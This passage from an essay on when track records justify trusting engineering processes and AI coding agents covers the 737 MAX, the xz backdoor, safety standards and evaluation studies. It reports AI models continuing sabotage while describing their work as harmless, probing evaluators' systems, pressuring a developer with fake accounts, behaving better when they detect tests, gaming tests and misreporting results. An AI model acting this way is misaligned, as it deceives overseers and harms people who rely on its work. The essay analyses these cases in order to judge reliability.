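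Under American rules, a manufacturer building on an existing approval has to assess only the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect. Boeing had not altered the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and nothing else on the MAX affected them, but they could affect MCAS. If one sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. This appears to have happened on the two flights that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA (2021) later listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

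The sensors' long service on older 737s was little evidence about this danger, because those aircraft did not have the function that a false reading could set off. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the approval in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed products. It judged that the rule worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their cumulative effects and with how systems and crews interact. The panel recommended that manufacturers also examine the areas that affect a change, which would have included the sensors.

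The missing reason to trust MCAS was an analysis of it as part of the whole aircraft, including the pilot. Boeing had based the function on data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without examining closely enough whether they still applied. It designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds without consistently updating the safety assessments. Boeing assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews on the two accident flights did not respond as assumed. Nobody had singled out MCAS for a study of how pilots would cope with it, so nobody had designed tests for that.

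Boeing could have carried out this analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that suitable methods existed at the time, but that Boeing and the FAA had applied some only partly and others not at all. The FAA was poorly placed to supply an independent reason, because it knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's plans for approving it were adequate.

### A helpful stranger

Nobody intended the records of the rocket, the shuttle and the airliner to mislead people, but in the case of xz, somebody built the record in order to be trusted.

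Most Linux systems include xz, a program that compresses files. For years one unpaid volunteer maintained it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements, and over the next two years became a co-maintainer who could publish new versions. Two versions that Jia Tan released in early 2024 contained hidden code. On some systems, the code would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely.

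Jia Tan's record showed competence and patience but almost nothing about intentions, because an honest volunteer and a careful attacker would both have sent good patches. More patches would not have helped to tell the two apart, since an attacker could decide how many to send before attacking.

Nobody other than the person who made the releases had checked them, so that independent reason to trust them was missing. Part of the attack was in the packaged archives that Linux distributors download but not in the public source code. Anyone could have compared the two, but such archives often contain extra generated files, so a difference would not necessarily have looked suspicious. The main malicious code was in the public source too, disguised as test data. A determined reviewer might have found it, but this was a volunteer project and no one was assigned to review the code.

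Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. Most distributors had so far put the new versions only into their test editions. Extending trust in stages kept the damage small, although this depended on one person being curious about a short delay.

### Rules for tools and components

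Engineering rules let people count a good record under certain conditions. A clear example is ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, whose second edition dates from 2018. The standard also covers the software tools that engineers use, such as compilers. A tool needs qualification if its errors could put a fault into the car or hide one, unless later checks would very probably catch the error.

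The standard offers four methods for qualifying a tool. For tools whose errors are least likely to be detected, it recommends them as follows. The columns show how dangerous a failure of the car's system would be, from A (least) to D (most).

| Method | Levels A and B | Levels C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Recommended |
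| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended |

Engineers can therefore rely much more on a record where a failure would do limited harm. As the danger grows, the preferred methods become testing the tool itself or having built it under strict rules from the start. A general review of how the supplier works then counts for less, as does the record, which fits the National Research Council's doubts about judging software by its process.

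To use the first method, a company must show that people have used the tool for the same purpose, in comparable ways and in a comparable setting. It needs enough data and systematic records of the tool's past malfunctions. It must also show that "the specification of the software tool is unchanged". The argument holds only for the version assessed, which is awkward for AI coding tools whose suppliers update them every few weeks.

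IEC 61508, a more general standard for safety-related electronics and software, has a similar provision for components that are "proven in use". Under its second edition (2010), even a component with a long history qualifies only if it has "a clearly restricted and specified functionality". The evidence must come from use of one specific configuration, under conditions the same as the new ones or close enough to them. If the conditions differ, the engineers must analyse the difference and test where necessary.

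The amount of failure-free experience required depends on the failure rate being claimed and the confidence wanted. For functions that operate continuously, the highest level in IEC 61508 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take 300 million hours without such a failure. ISO 26262's proven-in-use provision for vehicle parts, which is separate from the one for tools, sets a target of 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident for the most dangerous level. That corresponds to about 70% confidence in a rate below one in a billion hours. A part fitted to a million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would reach that total in three years. Few industrial components, and hardly any development tools, are used on that scale.

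DO-178C also lets aircraft software developers argue from service history, again only if the history is relevant enough and the problems were recorded well enough.

### Drugs and reactor parts

Drug regulators in the European Union used to accept a record alone as proof that a manufacturing process worked, but they no longer do. Annex 15 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice covers validation, which means showing that a process reliably yields a product of the right quality. Under the 2001 version, a company could validate a well-established process retrospectively, by examining past batches. It would normally review ten to thirty consecutive batches, including any failed ones, and could not use this method if it had recently changed the product, procedures or equipment.

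The revised annex, which took effect in October 2015, ended the practice: "Retrospective validation is no longer considered an acceptable approach." Under the traditional method, which is still allowed, a company usually needs only three consecutive batches, but it has to decide beforehand which features of the process matter, what to measure and which results would count as failure.

Three new batches can be better evidence than thirty old ones because the company makes them to test its account of the process, and the results can show that the account is wrong. Old batch records contain only what someone happened to measure at the time, and a reviewer who already knows that the drug sold without trouble can easily read them too favorably. Records still matter after validation, since companies must keep monitoring routine production for signs that the process is drifting.

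American nuclear regulators had another reason to limit the use of records, which was the risk of fraud. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to plant operators about counterfeit and fraudulently marketed parts. Operators often buy ordinary commercial parts, such as relays and valves, and must then show that they are good enough for safety equipment. The industry had four ways to do this: testing the part, surveying the supplier's quality controls, watching the part being made, and relying on the past performance of the supplier or the part.

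The commission accepted the fourth method but told operators not to use it alone unless they met two conditions. The performance data had to come from across the industry and bear directly on the part's critical characteristics and intended use. Someone also had to audit the manufacturer and confirm that it controlled changes to the design, materials and production process. In a 2017 guide, the commission endorsed, with some exceptions, the industry's updated version of the four methods. The federal regulation puts inspections, tests and analyses first, and lets a buyer supplement them "as necessary" with historical records, among other things.

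### Three conditions on a record

These rules come from very different industries but set much the same conditions for relying on a record. The past uses must resemble the next one, someone must have looked for failures and reported them, and the design must not have changed. Only the drug regulators refused to accept a record in place of validation even when it met all three conditions.

To meet the conditions, an engineer needs knowledge that the record does not contain. Judging whether two uses are similar requires knowing what the product is sensitive to. The difference that mattered between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 was how fast horizontal velocity built up. Only someone who understood the alignment software could have known to compare it, and without that comparison the rockets' many similarities would have looked convincing.

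Whether a record meets the condition on reporting depends on what people agree to call a failure. Before Challenger, a count of lost shuttles would have shown none, but a count of joints that behaved in ways their designers had not intended would have shown a problem in 1981 that then grew worse. A record is worth little unless people define failure before the results arrive, as the drug rules now require.

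Engineers can also be misled by a good record when the design hasn't changed. The 737's sensors were the same as before, but another system used their readings in a new way. IEC 61508 would require an engineer to consider the conditions of use as well as the part, so it covers this case better than a rule limited to the changed parts and whatever they affect.

None of the three conditions offers much protection against a supplier who means to deceive. Jia Tan's patches were for the same program as the later attack, other developers could see and report faults in them, and nothing formally changed when the contributor stopped helping. The nuclear regulator's audits come closer to protecting against this, because an auditor examines how the supplier controls changes and doesn't take past deliveries as proof. For xz, the equivalent would have been a second person who rebuilt each release from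 the public source and had to approve every file in it, including the test data.

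## Why can a good record say less when AI does the work?

Under ISO 26262, a software tool's good record counts only for the version that the carmaker assessed. The leading AI models seldom stay in use long enough to build such a record. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models in late October on work from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, each meeting 65% of the standard for a human employee. About three weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded their successors and found Anthropic's model 17 points ahead. A customer still treating the two suppliers as equals because of their October scores would have been out of date.

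### A new model every few weeks

Suppose the plant owner pays a supplier whose AI agent maintains the plant's software. In a year the agent makes 10,000 changes and none causes trouble. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 0.03%. But the supplier switched the agent to a new model twice during the year, and the current model made only the last 100 changes. For those changes alone, the rule gives a bound of 3%, which is a hundred times weaker. The right figure is probably between the two, depending on what the new model has in common with the old ones.

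The record depends partly on things outside the model, such as the tests, the limits on what the agent may touch and the people who approve its work. If those kept the faults out, most of the record still counts as evidence after the switch. The owner can't tell whether they did from the clean record alone, and would need to know how many bad changes the supplier's checks stopped.

Some strengths and weaknesses also persist from one model to the next. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index (166 to 164) but trailed it on software engineering (164 to 167). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on a different set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but was again weak at software engineering.

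A model's conduct may be harder to predict from its predecessors' conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started some Claude models partway through an episode of sabotage and looked at the cases where they continued it. In 65% of its cases, Mythos Preview reasoned about the sabotage while presenting its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know what caused the difference. An auditor who had learned from the other two models how far to trust a model's account of its work would have trusted Mythos Preview too much.

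Customers still count a firm's earlier jobs after some of its people leave, usually with good reason, because a firm normally replaces a few people at a time and those who stay teach the newcomers. But when a supplier switches the AI model that writes its code, the change is complete in one day.

That leaves the record of the company that trains the models, in which each model counts as one case. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods then applies with a small n, the number of past models. If a company's last six models all proved good enough, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that the seventh will be good enough at 7/8, whether each of the six completed a thousand tasks or a billion.

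### Selecting for a pass

If an agent misunderstands a task, the tests it writes can contain the same mistake. Tests that someone else writes avoid this, but a pass can still be misleading if the agent keeps trying until it gets one.

Suppose a test passes every correct controller and catches 95% of faulty ones. The agent writes many candidates, and the supplier delivers the first one that passes. The chance that this controller is correct depends on how often the agent gets that kind of job right.

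| Candidates that are correct | Correct ones that pass, per 10,000 | Faulty ones that pass, per 10,000 | Faulty share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |

On the hardest job, retrying hides failures that the owner would otherwise see. An agent with a single attempt would fail the test 94% of the time, and the owner would learn that the job was too hard for it. With up to 100 attempts, the agent gets a pass 99.8% of the time, but 83% of the controllers it delivers are faulty.

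Training can do the same thing more thoroughly. In the table's middle row, 10% of candidates are correct, 4.5% have faults that the test misses and 85.5% have faults that it catches. Suppose the developer rewards the agent for passing until it writes only programs that pass, and the ratio of correct programs to programs with missed faults stays the same. Then 69% of its programs are correct and 31% are faulty. The test is unchanged, but its detection rate has fallen from 95% to zero. If the missed faults are easier to produce than correct programs, more than 31% will be faulty.

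Models also pass tests in ways nobody intended. AISI built a monitor to detect forbidden shortcuts in its evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some. In one cybersecurity evaluation, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert.

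### What the maintainers thought

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the judgement of experts with a widely used check called SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an agent has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the agent can't see.

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to find out whether the tests were rejecting good work. That happened on only one of 27 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

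The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and adjusted the agents' results accordingly. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests.

Some rejections were for clumsy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, which would trouble the program's maintainers more than its users. In other cases the change broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. A track record that counts passes would include all of these as successes.

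METR warned against reading too much into the comparison with people. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review. Maintainers might also have recognised the human changes, since their projects had already adopted them. METR thought better instructions might fix many of the problems, and it did not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. It found only weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, and that evidence mostly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at release.

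The figure of one half describes agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, which several generations of models have since replaced. The study shows that a pass was much weaker evidence of good work than it appeared, but it can't show that training or selection caused the gap, because METR did not compare agents trained on such tests with agents that weren't.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that one model could not solve reliably. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, and many of these tests rejected correct work. It also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the benchmark's problems or solutions from memory, presumably because they had been in the training data. The benchmark could therefore underrate a model on some problems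 and overrate it on others.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The leading models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If both figures are right, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. In 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers thought the main defect was a test so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

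Passing the test is still useful evidence. In the table's middle row, selection reduces the faulty share from 90% to 31%, so an owner who needs a controller should prefer one that passed. The owner can also measure what the test misses by having an expert examine a random sample of delivered controllers, as METR did with its maintainers. This works as long as the supplier doesn't train or select agents on the expert's verdicts. Hiding the test is a weaker protection. StrongDM's agents can't see its descriptions of what a user would want, but if they keep revising a program until its score is high enough, the process still selects for faults the descriptions miss.

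### Hard tasks and easy ones

People who can do a harder job can nearly always do an easier one, so most people would trust an engineer who can analyse a suspension bridge to count the bolts in a bracket. In Norton's terms, this pattern is a background fact that lets success on hard jobs count as evidence about easy ones. The pattern is much less dependable for AI models.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the variants.

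A job often consists of many easy steps, so an agent with a single-try score of 97% can still make mistakes on many jobs. If it has a 97% chance of getting each step right and its mistakes are independent, it will get through twenty steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

Models fail at easy work less often than the exam results suggest, because each family of questions began with one that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The researchers also favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. At the plant, an agent might reason correctly about the valves but misread the piping diagram that shows which tank each valve feeds. The supplier could reduce this danger by giving the agent a written list of connections, but only if somebody already suspected that it might misread the diagram.

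Epoch found similar unevenness in longer work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its October test had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Hong and colleagues describe how it then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It carried out the technical part of the experiment but missed a mistake that a careful beginner might have noticed.

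In November, none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, including the two at the top of its general index. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly level on that index, but Hong found them 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. No model met the employee standard partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. In October it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once AI can do it, models will keep falling short on the tasks that remain.

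People have uneven abilities too. A brilliant engineer may be bad at filling in timesheets, but colleagues usually know this and have met similar engineers. A supplier could build up similar knowledge of a model by keeping a separate record for each kind of work, as CUBICS does for driving situations. But it is hard to decide on the kinds beforehand, and few people would have thought to keep a separate count for mugs without steam.

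### When a model recognises a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and to fully control their exhaust only during those tests. The cars' excellent laboratory results were real, but nobody could tell from them how much the cars polluted on the road. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

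An AI model can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. In one set of evaluations, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell test scenarios from real use when asked to. It warned that models might behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make its results less reliable.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one extra line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. Someone who had established that Fable 5.1 behaved much the same either way would have been wrong to assume this of Fable 5.2.

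The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. It compared a labelled test with an unlabelled one, so the rate in real work could differ from both. Over a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. Training may have improved its conduct, or it may have become better at spotting traps. It still exploited a flawed scoring method on a more ordinary programming task, which slightly favours the second explanation.

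The same question arose after a more serious incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve harmful code, similar to the attack on xz. Newer Claude models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being tested.

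More tests of the same kind can't settle such a disagreement. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would both pass every test they recognised. Similarly, an honest volunteer and Jia Tan would both have sent xz good patches.

Recognising a test may also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes nothing real is at stake may act more recklessly than it would in real work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security evaluations. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

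It would help to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and in which direction. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three other recent models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of what the model would have done without that awareness.

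Collecting the record from ordinary use, as the researchers did with the diesel cars, removes the need to disguise a test, but somebody still has to notice the failures. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one AI system to review another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make such review effective are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some have weakened faster than AISI expected. As that happens, a clean record from ordinary use becomes weaker evidence, because more failures could be going unseen.

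### What a supplier can do with a repeatable process

Nobody could ask the first valve firm to write the same controller 3,000 times, but an AI supplier could do it over a weekend. Such a sample gives a far better estimate of the probability that a program is fault-free than one program with a long history does. If the supplier runs an exhaustive check on all 3,000 controllers and finds no fault, the chance that the agent writes a faulty one for this job is below about 0.1%. The first firm's hundred deliveries gave a bound of 3%, but they covered different jobs and staff, and may have had faults that customers never noticed.

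The 0.1% figure applies to one job and one specification. If the specification omits the drain valve, the agent may omit it in all 3,000 runs. Repeating a job shows how consistent the agent is. To learn how it copes with other plants, a supplier must spread the runs over many jobs.

A supplier can also keep the process unchanged. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can keep running the same version for years, but without later improvements. When the supplier wants to switch, it can first give the new model the old jobs and compare the results. The owner in the earlier example would then have much more evidence than the new model's first 100 changes, provided the old jobs and their solutions had not been in its training data.

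Repeated runs also allow a kind of experiment that would be very hard with people. Peralice could add one line to a task and attribute the change in behaviour to that line, because each run began without any memory of the others. A human team that did the same job twice would remember the first time. OpenAI ran a model 64 times on the problems in SWE-bench Verified and used the inconsistent results to choose which problems its experts should examine. In OpenAI's later audit, AI agents helped to look for broken tasks and confirmed 200, while human engineers working from the same list marked 249. The agents made the search easier but missed some of what people found.

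Logs may be the largest advantage, because no human firm could search its employees' past work as completely as an AI developer can search its models' transcripts. Aircraft makers keep their internal data private, and even they have no record of everything their programmers tried and abandoned. Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins in July 2026 and later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known cases and no others as serious.

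But a log is useful only if someone looks in the right part of it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, selected with an AI agent's help, and missed some in which the model had internet access. One of those contained the fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic came across the missed transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR.

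## Can people know why an AI process is reliable?

The plant owner can learn from repeated runs and logs how often an AI agent does good work. An independent reason to trust the agent would also require some idea of why its work is good. The obstacle is opacity, which means that users cannot follow or assess the relevant steps of a process. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition Schmidt and Blatt quote, defined opacity relative to a person and a time. A valve program may be opaque to the owner today but clear to the engineer who wrote it, and the owner could learn to read it.

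Humphreys also described a kind of opacity that study can't remove. Koskinen (2023) explains in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that a process is essentially opaque to people if their own limits make it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which take too many steps too quickly for anyone to follow. A large AI model is also essentially opaque, or close to it. The software it writes usually isn't, because an engineer with enough time can read it.

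### Duede's argument

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asked what justifies scientists in relying on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI. Duede thinks this reliance can be justified, but not by a model's past accuracy alone, nor in the way people justify relying on instruments or experts. The argument concerns cases where people accept a model's output without verifying it separately. If they can verify it, the model's opacity does no harm.

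The past accuracy of deep learning in general is useless as evidence of reliability, because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have discarded. A particular model's record is better evidence, since its developers test it on examples they held back from training, but several models can do equally well on such a test and then behave very differently in use. Suppose two agents both read piping diagrams perfectly in testing. One follows the pipes, while the other has learned that valves with neighbouring numbers usually feed the same tank. The second agent will go wrong at the first plant that numbers its valves differently. An engineer could foresee this in an ordinary program by looking up the rule, but Duede argues that this is not possible with a neural network.

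This is right about new plants, but it doesn't rule out every use of a record. Duede adds that unusual cases are common in real data, so a test can miss many of them. The rule of three already allows for this. If the test cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same source, 3,000 clean trials put the failure rate below about 0.1%, however strange some cases are and however opaque the process is. A record isn't enough if the source changes, or if a failure would be so harmful that 0.1% is too high a rate. It may be enough for a supplier whose agent sorts the same kind of maintenance request every day, but a supplier whose agent designs controllers for unfamiliar plants needs other reasons to trust it.

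People often have good reason to rely on instruments they don't understand. Galileo kept improving his telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. Duede justifies this reliance by the physical process that connects such an instrument to the world. Radiation passing through a Geiger counter frees electrons, which free more electrons, and a charge forms whether or not the user knows why. Once people have found the conditions in which the instrument works, they can use it without understanding that process. But a neural network is a mathematical function, and no comparable physical process makes its output match the world.

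A model with fixed weights computes the same function every day, so experimenters could test it for limits as they did the thermometer, but they would learn less from each result about inputs they hadn't tested. Someone who has checked a thermometer at 20 and 30 degrees can trust it at 25, because mercury expands smoothly. There is no such assurance with neural networks. Koskinen describes a printed patch that looks to people like a small jumble of colours but made image classifiers report a toaster almost regardless of what else was in the picture. Ten thousand tests on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this flaw.

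Other instruments work by carrying out a procedure. A simulation may take far too many steps for anyone to check, but its makers know the equations, the mathematics behind the approximations and the conditions in which both hold. The makers of a neural network know its arithmetic, mostly weighted sums passed from layer to layer, but they don't know what rules that arithmetic amounts to or when those rules apply. Many researchers hope to find such rules, but in 2022 Duede saw no good reason to believe that networks contained any that people could understand.

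The remaining option is to rely on experts. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still accept the theorem because the mathematician is well regarded and others have reviewed the work. These indirect reasons are good only because somebody has examined the proof. Duede argues that even if a neural network has reasons for its output, nobody can examine them, so indirect reasons can't justify trusting the output.

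This step is more dated than the others because Duede was writing mainly about models that output a prediction or a label, whereas a current coding agent can write out an argument for its design. An engineer can check that argument as mathematicians check a proof. If the argument is sound, the valves cannot open together, whether or not the argument led the agent to the design. But many of an agent's reports include no argument to check. When an agent reports that it has read 40,000 lines of code and found no problem, the engineer still has to ask how reliable the agent is.

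### Looking inside a model

Later research has weakened two of Duede's premises. One was that there was no good reason to expect understandable rules inside a network. The other was that the methods then available only estimated how a model's output would change if its input changed.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that a pattern of internal activity representing Texas came between the pattern for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. They had predicted the effect of this change, and the prediction could have failed.

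Researchers studied how a language model adds two numbers. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it found the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The sum was correct, but someone who relied on that explanation would have been wrong about how the model found it.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make models easier to understand from the start by training small ones in which nearly all the weights were zero. They could then isolate complete mechanisms, such as one that determines whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. This mechanism is an understandable rule of the kind Duede doubted, but the model is far too weak to write a valve controller.

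None of this gives an engineer a general account of when a leading model's designs will be sound, which Duede thought a procedural instrument needs. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation covered one prompt. It may be more practical to answer narrower questions. For example, a plant owner might want to know only whether the agent took a sensor reading of 0 to mean open or closed.

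The tools also need justifying, because a program that explains a model may itself be biased or mistaken, and so may a second program used to explain the first. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call this the transparency regress. It ends either with a tool that people can examine for themselves or with one they accept on faith. Experiments like the one with Texas and California partly address this problem by testing the explanation against what the model then does, but another explanation might still predict the same result.

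### Several partial reasons

Duede mostly considers the familiar grounds one at a time, but several reasons might together justify relying on a model even if none is sufficient alone. Computational reliabilism is the best-developed version of this idea. Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed it for simulations in *Grounds for Trust*, starting from Goldman's reliabilism. In their version, a researcher who cites a method of checking as evidence that a simulation is reliable must be able to explain why that method is reliable. This makes it more useful to a buyer than Goldman's original theory, which did not require believers to have reasons for thinking the process reliable.

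They list four sources of such evidence. One is verification and validation, or comparing the program with the mathematics and its results with measurements. Another is agreement between models built on different assumptions. In their example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individuals and one that followed whole populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population-level simulation had 5–10% more of the population falling ill. The other two sources are expert knowledge and a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.

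A history of success is therefore one of four sources, and it is mainly a history of techniques. If a way of searching a database has worked in many earlier programs, that is some reason to trust a new program that uses it. This support is more like what beam theory provides for a new footbridge than what the first valve firm's hundred deliveries provide.

Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* and sorts the evidence, which he now calls reliability indicators, into three types. He states that reliability is more than a track record, because it concerns how a process would perform over a suitable range of cases. The examples on the right apply his types to an agent that designs valve controllers.

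| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, validation, the history of the techniques used | The agent does well on plants that were not in its training data |
| Scientific practice | Use of the field's knowledge and experts | A chemical engineer confirms that the designs allow for how the liquids react |
| Social scrutiny | Debate, replication, acceptance or rejection by others | An outside laboratory repeats the tests and publishes the failures |

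Durán's main example shows how one good indicator can mislead. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was not just an accident of fitting the data. Durán still judges the network unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not connected to any knowledge of them.

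Litmus tests worked before anyone had a theory to explain them, so the lack of a theory isn't enough reason to distrust a network that identifies criminals from their faces. But background knowledge gives us a reason to expect the network's pattern to fail elsewhere, however well it scored. If a country repealed a law, some people would stop being criminals overnight with no change to their faces.

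Scrutiny by other people can help even when nobody understands the software. Durán and Pozzi describe how the BenevolentAI system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team that had used the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it to those patients. The researchers based their warning on what doctors knew about the drug, and didn't need to know how the system had found it.

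The theory has weaknesses that its supporters acknowledge. Durán and Pozzi imagine a diagnostic system that misses one patient's cancer but still counts as reliable because it is right about nearly everyone else. They also worry that people who have only a few indicators will give them too much weight, a problem they call the tyranny of the few. Durán and Formanek offer no measure of how much each source should count.

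Being right most of the time is far too low a standard for the plant owner, because a rare failure can burst the tank. The owner would have to combine the indicators with a target failure rate, which the theory doesn't supply. The indicators may also overlap. If the supplier's experts admire the agent mainly because of its test scores, the owner should count their opinion and the scores as one reason.

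### Who answers for the work

Koskinen raises a different objection, that nobody can take informed responsibility for the results of an essentially opaque AI model because nobody fully understands how it reaches them. Scientists constantly use results that they could not check for themselves. They trust colleagues who can be held responsible for carelessness or fraud, and they support that trust with training, peer review and records that others can inspect. An instrument fits into this arrangement as long as somebody understands it and will answer for it. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe current practice well, but says they deal only with reliability, not responsibility.

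*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which applies computational reliabilism to people working with AI, partly addresses this. Its indicators include the institutional practices that keep a system's reliability open to challenge, audit and correction. Those practices depend on people who know enough to make a challenge.

Responsibility may not require full understanding. Doctors were accountable for prescribing aspirin long before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A supplier could likewise promise to test an agent's work, watch for failures and pay for the damage, which would give it a reason to be careful. But the promise does little good if the supplier can't tell when something has gone wrong. A scientist will notice, as Koskinen says, when a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but may well miss a subtler mistake.

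Koskinen also considers the reply that human minds are opaque too. In science, a claim needs a public justification that others can examine, however someone came up with it. This helps the case for AI-written software more than Koskinen's argument might suggest, because others can examine the code even though the model is opaque. A developer who understands the code could therefore be the responsible person, but this depends on whether developers who work with AI do understand it.

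### Do developers understand what AI writes?

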